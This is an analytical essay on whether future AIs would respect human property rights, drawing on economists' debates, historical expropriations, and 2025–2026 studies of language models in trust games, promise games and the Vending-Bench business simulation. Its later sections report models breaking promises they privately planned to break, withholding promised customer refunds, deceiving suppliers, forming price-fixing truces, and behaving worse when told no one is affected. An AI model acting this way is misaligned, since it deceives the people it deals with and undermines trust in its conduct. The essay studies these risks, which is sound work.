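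The speed of this world puts its human retirees at risk. In a 2016 debate with Hanson on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan supposed that each generation of emulations had only a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating humans. He calculated that humans would then face a risk of about 40 percent every calendar year, which implies about a hundred generations a year. If a generation lasts 25 subjective years and emulations run a thousand times faster than humans, 40 generations pass each year and the annual risk is about 18 percent. At that speed, even with a tenth of Caplan's risk per generation, a human who retired for fifty years would have a 63 percent chance of losing everything.

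Hanson answered that he had offered "a reasonable hope" and could say little about what would happen after the first year or two. Caplan's calculation also assumes that the danger never falls, but a convention might become safer as more owners came to rely on it.

### Why nobody expropriates Alaska

Guive uses Alaska to explain why AIs might want to keep the shared law. He estimates the state's wealth, excluding federal property, at roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it, and they would win any war that followed. He thinks they refrain partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly because the seizure would make every other owner wonder who was next, and people would then work and invest less.

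On this view, property is a focal point, an arrangement people follow because they expect everyone else to. It doesn't require owners to like one another, be equally strong or even trade. Salib and Goldstein's case for AI rights depends on AIs wanting something from humans, but Guive's could hold even if humans did nothing except collect their income.

If other Americans seized Alaska's wealth and split it equally, each would get about $3,000. If together they own a hundred times as much as Alaskans do, the seizure would leave them worse off if it cut the value of their own property by more than 1 percent. Similarly, if humans owned 10 percent of everything, AIs would lose by taking humans' share if the value of their own property then fell by more than about 11 percent. If humans owned half, AIs would gain unless their own property became worthless.

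Fear of a bad precedent therefore protects humans best once AIs own almost everything, and least when AIs first become able to take human property, because humans would still own most property at that point. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview from February 2026, Filan asked Assadi how his proposal fits with alignment. Assadi expects the first AIs to be easy to align, and thinks property rights would become the main protection when the values of later AIs drifted.

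### Three other conventions

AIs could settle on a different rule about who may own things. Guive considers three:

- **One superintelligence owns everything.** He concedes that property rights would then protect nobody, because there would be no other owner to alarm. It would probably take an AI that improved itself very fast, and he puts the chance of such an explosion at 5 to 10 percent, partly because it would have to happen with a fixed supply of chips. He calls the data behind such estimates extremely noisy.
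- **Only AIs with superhuman powers of coordination own things.** He replies that even rational parties fail to agree when they hide information or can't bind their future selves, and that greater intelligence wouldn't remove these problems entirely. Large differences in sophistication are also compatible with shared property. Amazon uses legal and software systems that a man selling ice cream on the beach may never understand, but it doesn't take his ice cream.
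- **Only AIs own things, simply because they are AIs.** He thinks most ways of dividing the world in two don't lead to war, and that future alliances could mix humans and AIs. Denying AIs all rights would make this division more obvious, as slavery did between slaves and free people in past revolts.

The ice cream seller is a weak example, because a government stronger than Amazon protects him. No one would be strong enough to protect humans from a dominant AI order in the same way.

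Guive also argues that conquerors rarely took everything. In the interview he says the Mongols planned to kill the population of conquered China and turn the land into pasture, until their adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded them to tax the people instead. The Spanish made the Aztec royal family nobles because that made Mexico easier to run. But these people were useful to their conquerors, so both cases fit Thompson's model of a patient ruler who taxes his subjects better than they fit a convention that protects people who aren't useful.

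The British colonization of Tasmania is the closest case he finds to a rational total expropriation. The Tasmanians had been isolated for about 12,000 years, and the gap in technology was enormous. They had never shared a system of property with the British and had no authorities with whom the settlers could negotiate. He concludes that humans would be in most danger if they suddenly met a powerful, separate society of AIs, and safer if many kinds of AI developed slowly inside human institutions and came to depend on human property law.

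Guive told Filan that even if humans took his advice, the risk of something like extinction or human slavery would be about 5 to 10 percent, and perhaps twice that if they didn't. He also expects wars and revolutions in which some people lose their property, so a pensioner could lose everything in a future that Guive would count as a success.

### The farmer and the hen

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the AI researchers who wrote If Anyone Builds It, doubt that AIs would take the robbery of humans as a warning. You wouldn't think a farmer was a thief and refuse to do business with him because he took eggs from a hen. Similarly, AIs could respect one another's property and take ours "without any tension or contradiction". Yudkowsky and Soares think every AI would much prefer this to pretending that slow and stupid primates own most of the Earth.

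Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose founders give most of the property to mice and require the human residents to obey them. The mice make decisions by running over a board marked with options. Nobody could predict the date of the revolution or the next constitution, but the humans would surely end up in charge. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a similar outcome under any law that leaves most property with owners who cannot defend it.

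The comparisons leave out two things Guive relies on: the same law gives both groups their property, and the stronger group expects that it could one day be in the weaker group's position. The law that gives a farmer his barn gives hens no property, and he doesn't expect to be in their position. Human retirees can't defend their property by force either, but the younger people who uphold the law expect to retire one day. Whether AIs would be more like the farmer or the younger people depends on how they acquired their own property and what they expected to happen to them.

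Yudkowsky and Soares also think there may never be many independent AIs. One might overtake its rivals and stay ahead, or several might merge or build a joint successor. They say this is hard to predict, but the possibility makes them distrust a plan that needs AIs to remain separate.

### Inspecting minds instead of judging conduct

In Cole and Kehoe's theory, reputation matters because partners have to judge a government's character by its conduct. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that AIs might inspect one another's minds instead. If one AI saw another rob humans, it could check whether the other also planned to rob AIs.

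Yudkowsky and Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studied a simple version of this in a 2014 paper. Programs played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, and each could read the other's code. One program, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two FairBots seem stuck, since each is waiting for a proof about the other. A result in logic called Löb's theorem gets them out:

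1. If there were a proof that both cooperate, both would find it and cooperate.
2. Because their code is open, anyone can prove that step 1 is true.
3. Löb's theorem says that if a system can prove "this statement is true if it is provable", then it can prove the statement itself.
4. So a proof that both cooperate exists. Both find it, and both cooperate.

Neither program depends on a good record or the threat of future punishment. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect real AIs to rely on proofs. But they think AIs could reach similar results by other kinds of reasoning, or could jointly build a third AI they both trusted and gradually hand it power.

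Humans couldn't take part, because they can't read an AI's mind well enough. Suppose a young AI promises humans a large share of the universe if they let it grow. Yudkowsky and Soares point out on If Anyone Builds It that the AI may be sincere and still be unable to bind the superintelligence it becomes, much as few adults feel bound by promises they made at age four. Humans also couldn't tell in advance which AIs would keep such a promise.

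They compare humans to someone buying a used car for $8,000. The car is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't, so a buyer who can't tell whether it works should pay only if it is at least 80 percent likely to. But a dishonest dealer who recognizes such a buyer will bring out the broken cars. An AI might likewise keep its deals with other AIs, which could check its intentions, but cheat humans, who couldn't.

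Guive doubts that inspection would work so well even between AIs. Neural networks are hard to understand, even for the networks themselves, and a party helping to build a shared enforcer could hide a back door that a less capable partner would miss. If he is right, weaker AIs would have some of the same trouble inspecting stronger ones as humans would, and would still have to judge them by their conduct.

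Perfect inspection might not reassure weaker AIs either. If they found that the strong AIs followed a rule of never robbing an AI, they could see humans lose everything without worrying about their own property. If the rule was to rob anyone who had stopped being useful, they would know that they would eventually be robbed too. They would also have to predict what the strong AIs' successors would do, since a promise to an AI is no better than one to a human if the next version can ignore it.

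### Who expects to be next

Filan proposes that AIs could stop protecting the property of anyone who produces nothing. In reply, Guive imagines three grades of AI. The weakest still have work when humans no longer do, but they too will probably become obsolete while still owning their savings. They therefore have reason to oppose a rule that allows taking property from those who are no longer useful.

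How much reason A AIs have to protect human property depends on how soon they will become obsolete. Suppose an A AI owns property worth 10 and would get 1 as its share of what humans own. If it will soon be obsolete, it should refuse the share when the precedent would raise its chance of losing everything by more than 10 percentage points. But if it expects to be useful for another fifty years and spends its income in the meantime, losing the 10 at the end costs it only about 0.9 today at a discount rate of 5 percent. It would then take the 1 even if it were certain to lose its own property later. At the 31 percent rate in the earlier example of a very fast-growing economy, the same would be true of an AI with only nine years left.

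Rapid progress would make AIs obsolete sooner, which might offset this. Filan points out that progress could eventually run out, or that AIs might stay useful through upgrades. Guive asks why humans couldn't be upgraded too. Filan thinks AIs would be easier to upgrade, because their makers can design them for it.

Some AIs might never fear obsolescence. Filan imagines that these AIs make up 60 percent of the workforce and weaker AIs the other 40 percent. Guive replies that the weaker AIs might stage something like a general strike if the strong ones robbed humans. Suppose the weaker AIs earn 40 a year and human property yields 3. If fear of being robbed next led them to demand 10 percent more pay, the strong AIs would pay an extra 4 a year to gain 3.

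But the strong AIs could also seize the weaker ones' computers and run copies of themselves on them. Americans who conquered Alaska couldn't do anything similar. Guive thinks the weaker AIs might threaten to destroy their own computers before they could be seized, and that small, cheap models might always suit some jobs best. He and Filan agree that nobody knows how hard the computers would be to destroy.

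Filan also asks why people kill pigs if they expect stronger minds to judge them by how they treat weaker ones. Guive answers that pigs don't take part in any agreement against killing, and that most people have never considered how stronger minds might judge them, whereas AIs will know that better AIs are coming. But Filan points out that most people who work on AI risk aren't vegetarian either. This is only weak evidence about AIs, because one person's diet hardly affects how AIs will behave. However, an AI deciding whether to rob a human might likewise conclude that its own theft would hardly weaken property rights in general.

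Theft could also spread among AIs. If each of a hundred AIs independently had a 0.5 percent chance of starting to expropriate humans, the chance that at least one would start would be about 39 percent, and the others would then have less reason to respect human property. Guive suggests that AIs would police one another to protect the system, as he thinks the United States should have policed settlers on Cherokee land. Filan replies that it would have been hard for the United States to police President Andrew Jackson. Other AIs might punish a single thief, but if those who run the AI order decided to cancel human titles, nobody would be left to enforce them.

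### Firms that watched other firms lose

Governments have often broken contracts with foreign companies where other foreign companies could see it, and how those other companies responded is one of the better human tests of the argument. The political scientist Rachel Wellhausen counts at least 150 nationalizations of foreign investments from 1990 to 2013, and well over 550 public lawsuits by foreign investors against governments. In *The Shield of Nationality*, she argues that firms treat a broken contract as a warning mainly when the victim comes from their own country. Using data from 1990 to 2008, Wellhausen (2015) found in *Investor–State Disputes* that firms tend to divert investment or leave after a breach against a firm of their own nationality, but are otherwise unlikely to do anything costly to the government.

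In 2012, for example, the United States suspended Argentina's trade benefits because Argentina owed two American firms $300 million in legal awards. Months later, Argentina expropriated the Spanish-owned YPF, and Spain stopped buying Argentine biodiesel. Neither the United States nor Spain publicly took up the other's case, and within months Argentina was looking for investors in Britain and elsewhere.

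Although these firms all owned property in the same foreign country, they didn't see themselves as one class. In Wellhausen's account, firms of the same nationality do see themselves that way, because they depend on the same investment treaties, diplomats and relations between governments. Sharing an industry doesn't have this effect, since one firm's loss may be its competitor's gain. If AIs behaved similarly, they would respond to a default on humans only if their own property depended on the same protections.

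Wellhausen also finds that governments break more contracts when their foreign investors come from a wider range of countries, because they can lose investors from one country and keep the rest. This raises a difficulty for Guive's argument, which needs many different AIs so that no single one can take everything. With many kinds of AI, an AI order might be able to rob one kind of owner after another without alarming a majority.

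The comparison has limits. Firms of one nationality can call on their government to retaliate, so they may respond partly because they expect its support rather than because they fear being next. The expropriating governments also usually took property from particular firms. Canceling the property of all humans at once would be a much larger break with the law and might worry owners who would ignore a single nationalization.

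### Making humans part of the same class

On this argument, humans' safety depends less on whether AIs want secure property than on which class of owners AIs think humans belong to. If a human's shares are seized, other AIs might see a robbed shareholder or just a human. They are more likely to see a shareholder if humans and AIs hold identical shares and no register records which owners are human, as with the pooled bonds described earlier. It would also help if the same courts decided both kinds of claim, and if AIs and humans owned companies and investment funds together. An AI order that wanted to rob only humans would then have to identify them and write a new rule for them, and every AI owner would see how easily it could do so.

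Humans could also exchange some of their pensions and promised transfers for ordinary shares or bonds while they still had the power to do so.

AI owners have more reason to protect human property if the weakest of them are only slightly more capable than humans. Any line drawn just above humans will look arbitrary to those owners, and they may expect it to move. They would have less reason to fear this if even the weakest were a thousand times more capable than humans, because the line would be obvious. Retired AIs living on their savings would be the most natural allies of human owners, as Hanson's retired emulations would be, since a rule against idle owners would harm both.

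Most of this would have to be in place before AIs could write their own law. Humans would also have to let AIs own property, and Guive expects AIs to end up controlling most property in almost any case.

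## Experiments with AI agents that owe money or have made promises

The case for AIs protecting human property depends on guesses about how AIs would reason. Researchers can test some of these guesses by putting today's language models in situations where they could keep money they owe or profit by breaking a promise. In studies from 2025 and 2026, the same model often behaved well in one setting and badly in another, depending on its instructions and what it stood to gain.

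### Trust games

In the trust game, a standard experiment in economics, one player gets some money and may send part of it to another. The experimenter triples that part, and the second player decides how much to return. Suppose the sender starts with $10 and sends $5. If the receiver returns half of the tripled $15, the sender ends up with $12.50 and the receiver with $7.50, so both gain. But the receiver would earn more by returning nothing, and a sender who foresees this sends nothing.

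This resembles a loan that no court will enforce. The tripling corresponds to the return on a good investment, and the lender breaks even when a third of the tripled money comes back. But unlike a borrower, the receiver never agrees to pay a particular sum, so keeping everything breaks no promise.

People are more trusting than the theory predicts. *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025) reports that human senders typically give up about half of their money, even in a single round, and that trust had collapsed in newer GPT models. That result is about senders, who act as lenders, but the receiver's behavior is more relevant to debt.

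*Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) compared models with humans as senders and receivers in a trust game. In a single round, the models showed some trust and reciprocity, even when researchers told them to be selfish. Over repeated rounds, where repaying could earn a receiver further loans, they repaid quite differently from humans. A model that repays in a single round has no further loan to gain, but it may be imitating the people in its training text.

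*Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) put 20 models in the receiver's position, with transfers of 0 to 8 that the experimenters tripled. Each model first saw one example of an earlier exchange. The researchers then tried to predict its repayment from that example and the model's prior expectations about people. This method assumes that one example can shift how much a model repays. If so, a model's generosity in such a game may not reflect a settled disposition.

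A general reputation protects creditors only if others respond to a default, so it also matters how an AI treats a partner with a bad record. *Social Priors* (2026) trained some models to be prosocial and others to be antisocial, then had them play as senders. Both groups sent nothing after three exchanges in which the partner had returned little. After ten such exchanges, the antisocial models still sent almost nothing, but the longer record of bad faith made the prosocial models more willing to lend, and they sent $4.30.

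The study also varied how the partner was described. After ten exchanges in which the partner had repaid well, the antisocial models sent $7.30 to an unspecified person but $3.70 to someone described as using an AI assistant. The prosocial models sent about $8.60 to each. Because both descriptions were of people, the comparison doesn't show whether a model would treat a debt to a human differently from the same debt to an AI.

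### Promises that pay to break

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested whether nine models would keep a public promise when they could break it in private. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six different games once, in groups of three to five, and saw the other players' promises before acting. The researchers asked each model five times and used its most common answer.

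In one of these games, the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split the bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 to the person who eats it and costs 8, while a cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. If everyone keeps a promise to order the cheap dish, each diner gains 3. If only one diner breaks the promise, that diner gains 6.8 and the others gain 1.8 each.

On average, the models broke 56.6 percent of their promises, but many of these breaches hurt nobody. When a model could gain at the group's expense by breaking a promise, the closest equivalent to strategic default, it broke the promise 38.4 percent of the time, compared with 72.9 percent when it could gain without harming the group. The models may therefore have given some weight to other players' losses, although the two situations mostly arose in different games.

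These rates may overstate how readily the models would break promises of their own, because the researchers chose the promises and the prompts told each model to maximize its payout. Most models also broke their promises without acknowledging it in their written reasoning, so they may have treated an assigned promise as just another fact about the game.

In the companion study *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama-4-Maverick make their own promises. Groups of five played the same six games for ten rounds, and the researchers ran each combination 20 times. In every round, each model wrote a private plan, announced a move and then acted. Afterwards, the models saw what everyone had done and rated one another's trustworthiness.

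GPT-5.2 broke 96.7 percent of its promises in the Diner's Dilemma but 15.3 percent in the game Weakest Link. Claude broke 61.9 percent in a game where someone has to volunteer for a lower payoff, and none in Weakest Link. In the cases with the most broken promises, the models had privately planned more than 90 percent of the breaches, announcing one move while intending another.

Claude's perfect record in Weakest Link is less impressive than it sounds, because a player who expects the others to keep their promises has no reason to break its own. Each player's reward depends on the lowest effort anyone makes. If all five promise an effort of 5 and keep their word, each gets 5. If one of them delivers only 4, that player gets 4.

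A high rate of broken promises can be equally misleading. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama broke 98.4 percent of its promises by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one. All five players were better off than if they had ordered what they announced. GPT-5.2 broke promises about as often, but its players all ordered the expensive dish and received a payoff of only 2 each.

Experience changed some of this behavior. Claude broke every promise in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, 6 percent in the second and between 12 and 28 percent after that. In a game about contributing to a shared pool, it broke nearly all its promises at first but only 8 percent in the tenth and last round. A purely selfish player should break its promises in the last round, since doing so can't hurt it later, but Shi and colleagues never varied whether the models knew which round was last. A player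 can also break a smaller share of its promises by promising less.

Models from different companies sometimes differed in whether they treated announced promises as binding. The resulting gaps in payoffs appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. AIs that don't share an understanding of promises would have more trouble upholding the kind of property convention Guive hopes for.

Neither study included a weaker partner, since every player in a game had the same moves and payoffs. The studies also had no human players for comparison, so we can't say whether people would have kept more promises under the same instructions.

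### Unpaid refunds

Business simulations come closer to ordinary debt, because the business owes a particular sum to a customer who bought a faulty product. In the best known, Vending-Bench from the startup Andon Labs, a model runs a vending machine business.

Early models were too confused for us to infer much about honesty from their conduct. *Vending-Bench* (2025) found that even the best of them sometimes lost track of their orders and abandoned the business. In *Reality*, a Latent Space podcast interview, Andon Labs' founders recalled that Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to shut down its business, was still charged $2 a day for its location, and reported the charge to the FBI as cybercrime.

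The second version lasts a full simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers and customers who demand refunds. According to Epoch AI, a research group, the main score is a model's final bank balance, averaged over five runs. The model's instructions are to do whatever it takes to maximize that balance.

Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a $3.50 refund for an expired Snickers bar and never sent it. It had considered being honest, but reasoned that every dollar mattered and that answering more emails would cost more than the refund. According to Claude World, a website about Claude, it listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successful strategies at the end of the year and estimated this had saved hundreds of dollars.

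Results for later Claude models varied. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reported no lies about refunds. The company's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 had reasoned it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation.

In six July runs of a competitive version of the vending test, Claude Opus 5 paid customers a total of $8.54 in refunds, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that in one run, Opus 5 decided to ignore refund emails because it saw no clear penalty for doing so. Sol still won, with a final balance of about $7,400 to Opus 5's $7,000, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. Sol's refunds averaged about $109 a run, or roughly 1.5 percent of its final balance.

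The models also made promises to one another. Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its rivals, compared with two for Sol and one for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The models knew that their rivals were AIs, so Opus 5's bad faith evidently wasn't limited to humans. But some of these agreements seem to have been price-fixing deals, and the simulated customers were better off without them.

The founders told Latent Space that they had run each model about ten times, and that models from OpenAI and Google almost never lied in these ways. The difference between companies is striking, but the number of runs is small. Language models also play the suppliers, so identical strategies can produce different results (*E-Commerce Bench*, 2026). There is also no human comparison for refunds, because Andon Labs estimated only how much money a competent person would make.

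The published accounts focus more on models deceiving suppliers than on unpaid supplier bills. Fable 5, for example, falsely told one supplier that a competitor had quoted a lower price. By contrast, Opus 4.8 paid a supplier more than $9,000 for an overpriced membership in one run.

Vending-Bench comes close to testing whether agents repay when their reputation isn't at stake, because a cheated customer can do little to hurt the business. In the competitive version, models could complain to the management, but every complaint got the same automatic reply and led to no action. The obvious next experiment is to repeat the simulated year with customers who warn one another and stop buying. Bulow and Rogoff would presumably expect more refunds only if the lost sales cost more than the refunds.

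### When the model suspects a test

Andon Labs did vary some of the instructions. When it told a model that it was in a simulation where its actions affected nobody, the model behaved even worse. When it told models that they would be scored only on ethics, not money, the bad behavior stopped. Between these extremes, the models behaved more aggressively as the instructions became more aggressive.

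A model may be less careful if it believes that nobody in a scenario is real, but it may also be more careful when it thinks somebody is watching. For its safety report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tried to reduce the second effect. Researchers compared the model's internal activity on prompts that described a test and prompts that described an ordinary conversation, then suppressed the difference while the model worked through other tests.

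Misbehavior increased moderately in one set of tests, mostly because the model went along with more harmful requests. Deception of users rose less. In separate tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misbehavior stayed near zero. This is mildly reassuring, but the intervention didn't remove all signs that the model suspected a test. In the blackmail test, the model's internal activity still often suggested suspicion even when its writing didn't mention any.

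None of this shows whether a model would pay a refund if it were sure that the customer was real and nobody was checking.

### Debtors that humans can still switch off

Companies train today's models to be helpful and cooperative, and people can read much of what the models write, retrain them or shut them down. The models in these studies also had no power over anyone they owed. A dominant AI order would differ in all these respects, so the studies are weak evidence of how it would treat human claims, whether or not the models paid the refunds they owed.

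In 2025 Anthropic had Claude run a small shop for real customers in its office, and they talked it into discounts and free goods, including a tungsten cube (Willison, 2025). This may show only that a model trained to please people is easy to persuade. Andon Labs had also placed machines run by AI agents in the offices of several AI companies, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), but Andon's staff could still handle the ordering and restocking.

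The reasons models give for behaving well may be more informative than how often they do so. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned down price-fixing in Vending-Bench, saying integrity mattered more than short-term gains. When Opus 4.8 turned down unethical actions, it seemed to do so mostly to avoid punishment. Both models would look honest while humans could punish them, but only the first reason could still apply once humans had lost that power. Even Sonnet 4.5's answer would be little guarantee, because a model's stated reasons can be wrong or can change with the next version.

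Opus 4.6's failure to pay a customer $3.50 also weakens the hope that a very rich AI would honor small claims because they cost it almost nothing. The model skipped the payment because it had been told to count every dollar of its balance, and it treated even the effort of sending an email as a reason not to pay. If a very rich AI reasoned the same way, the claims most likely to survive would be those that take less effort to pay than to refuse, such as a pension that an existing system pays automatically unless somebody decides to stop it.
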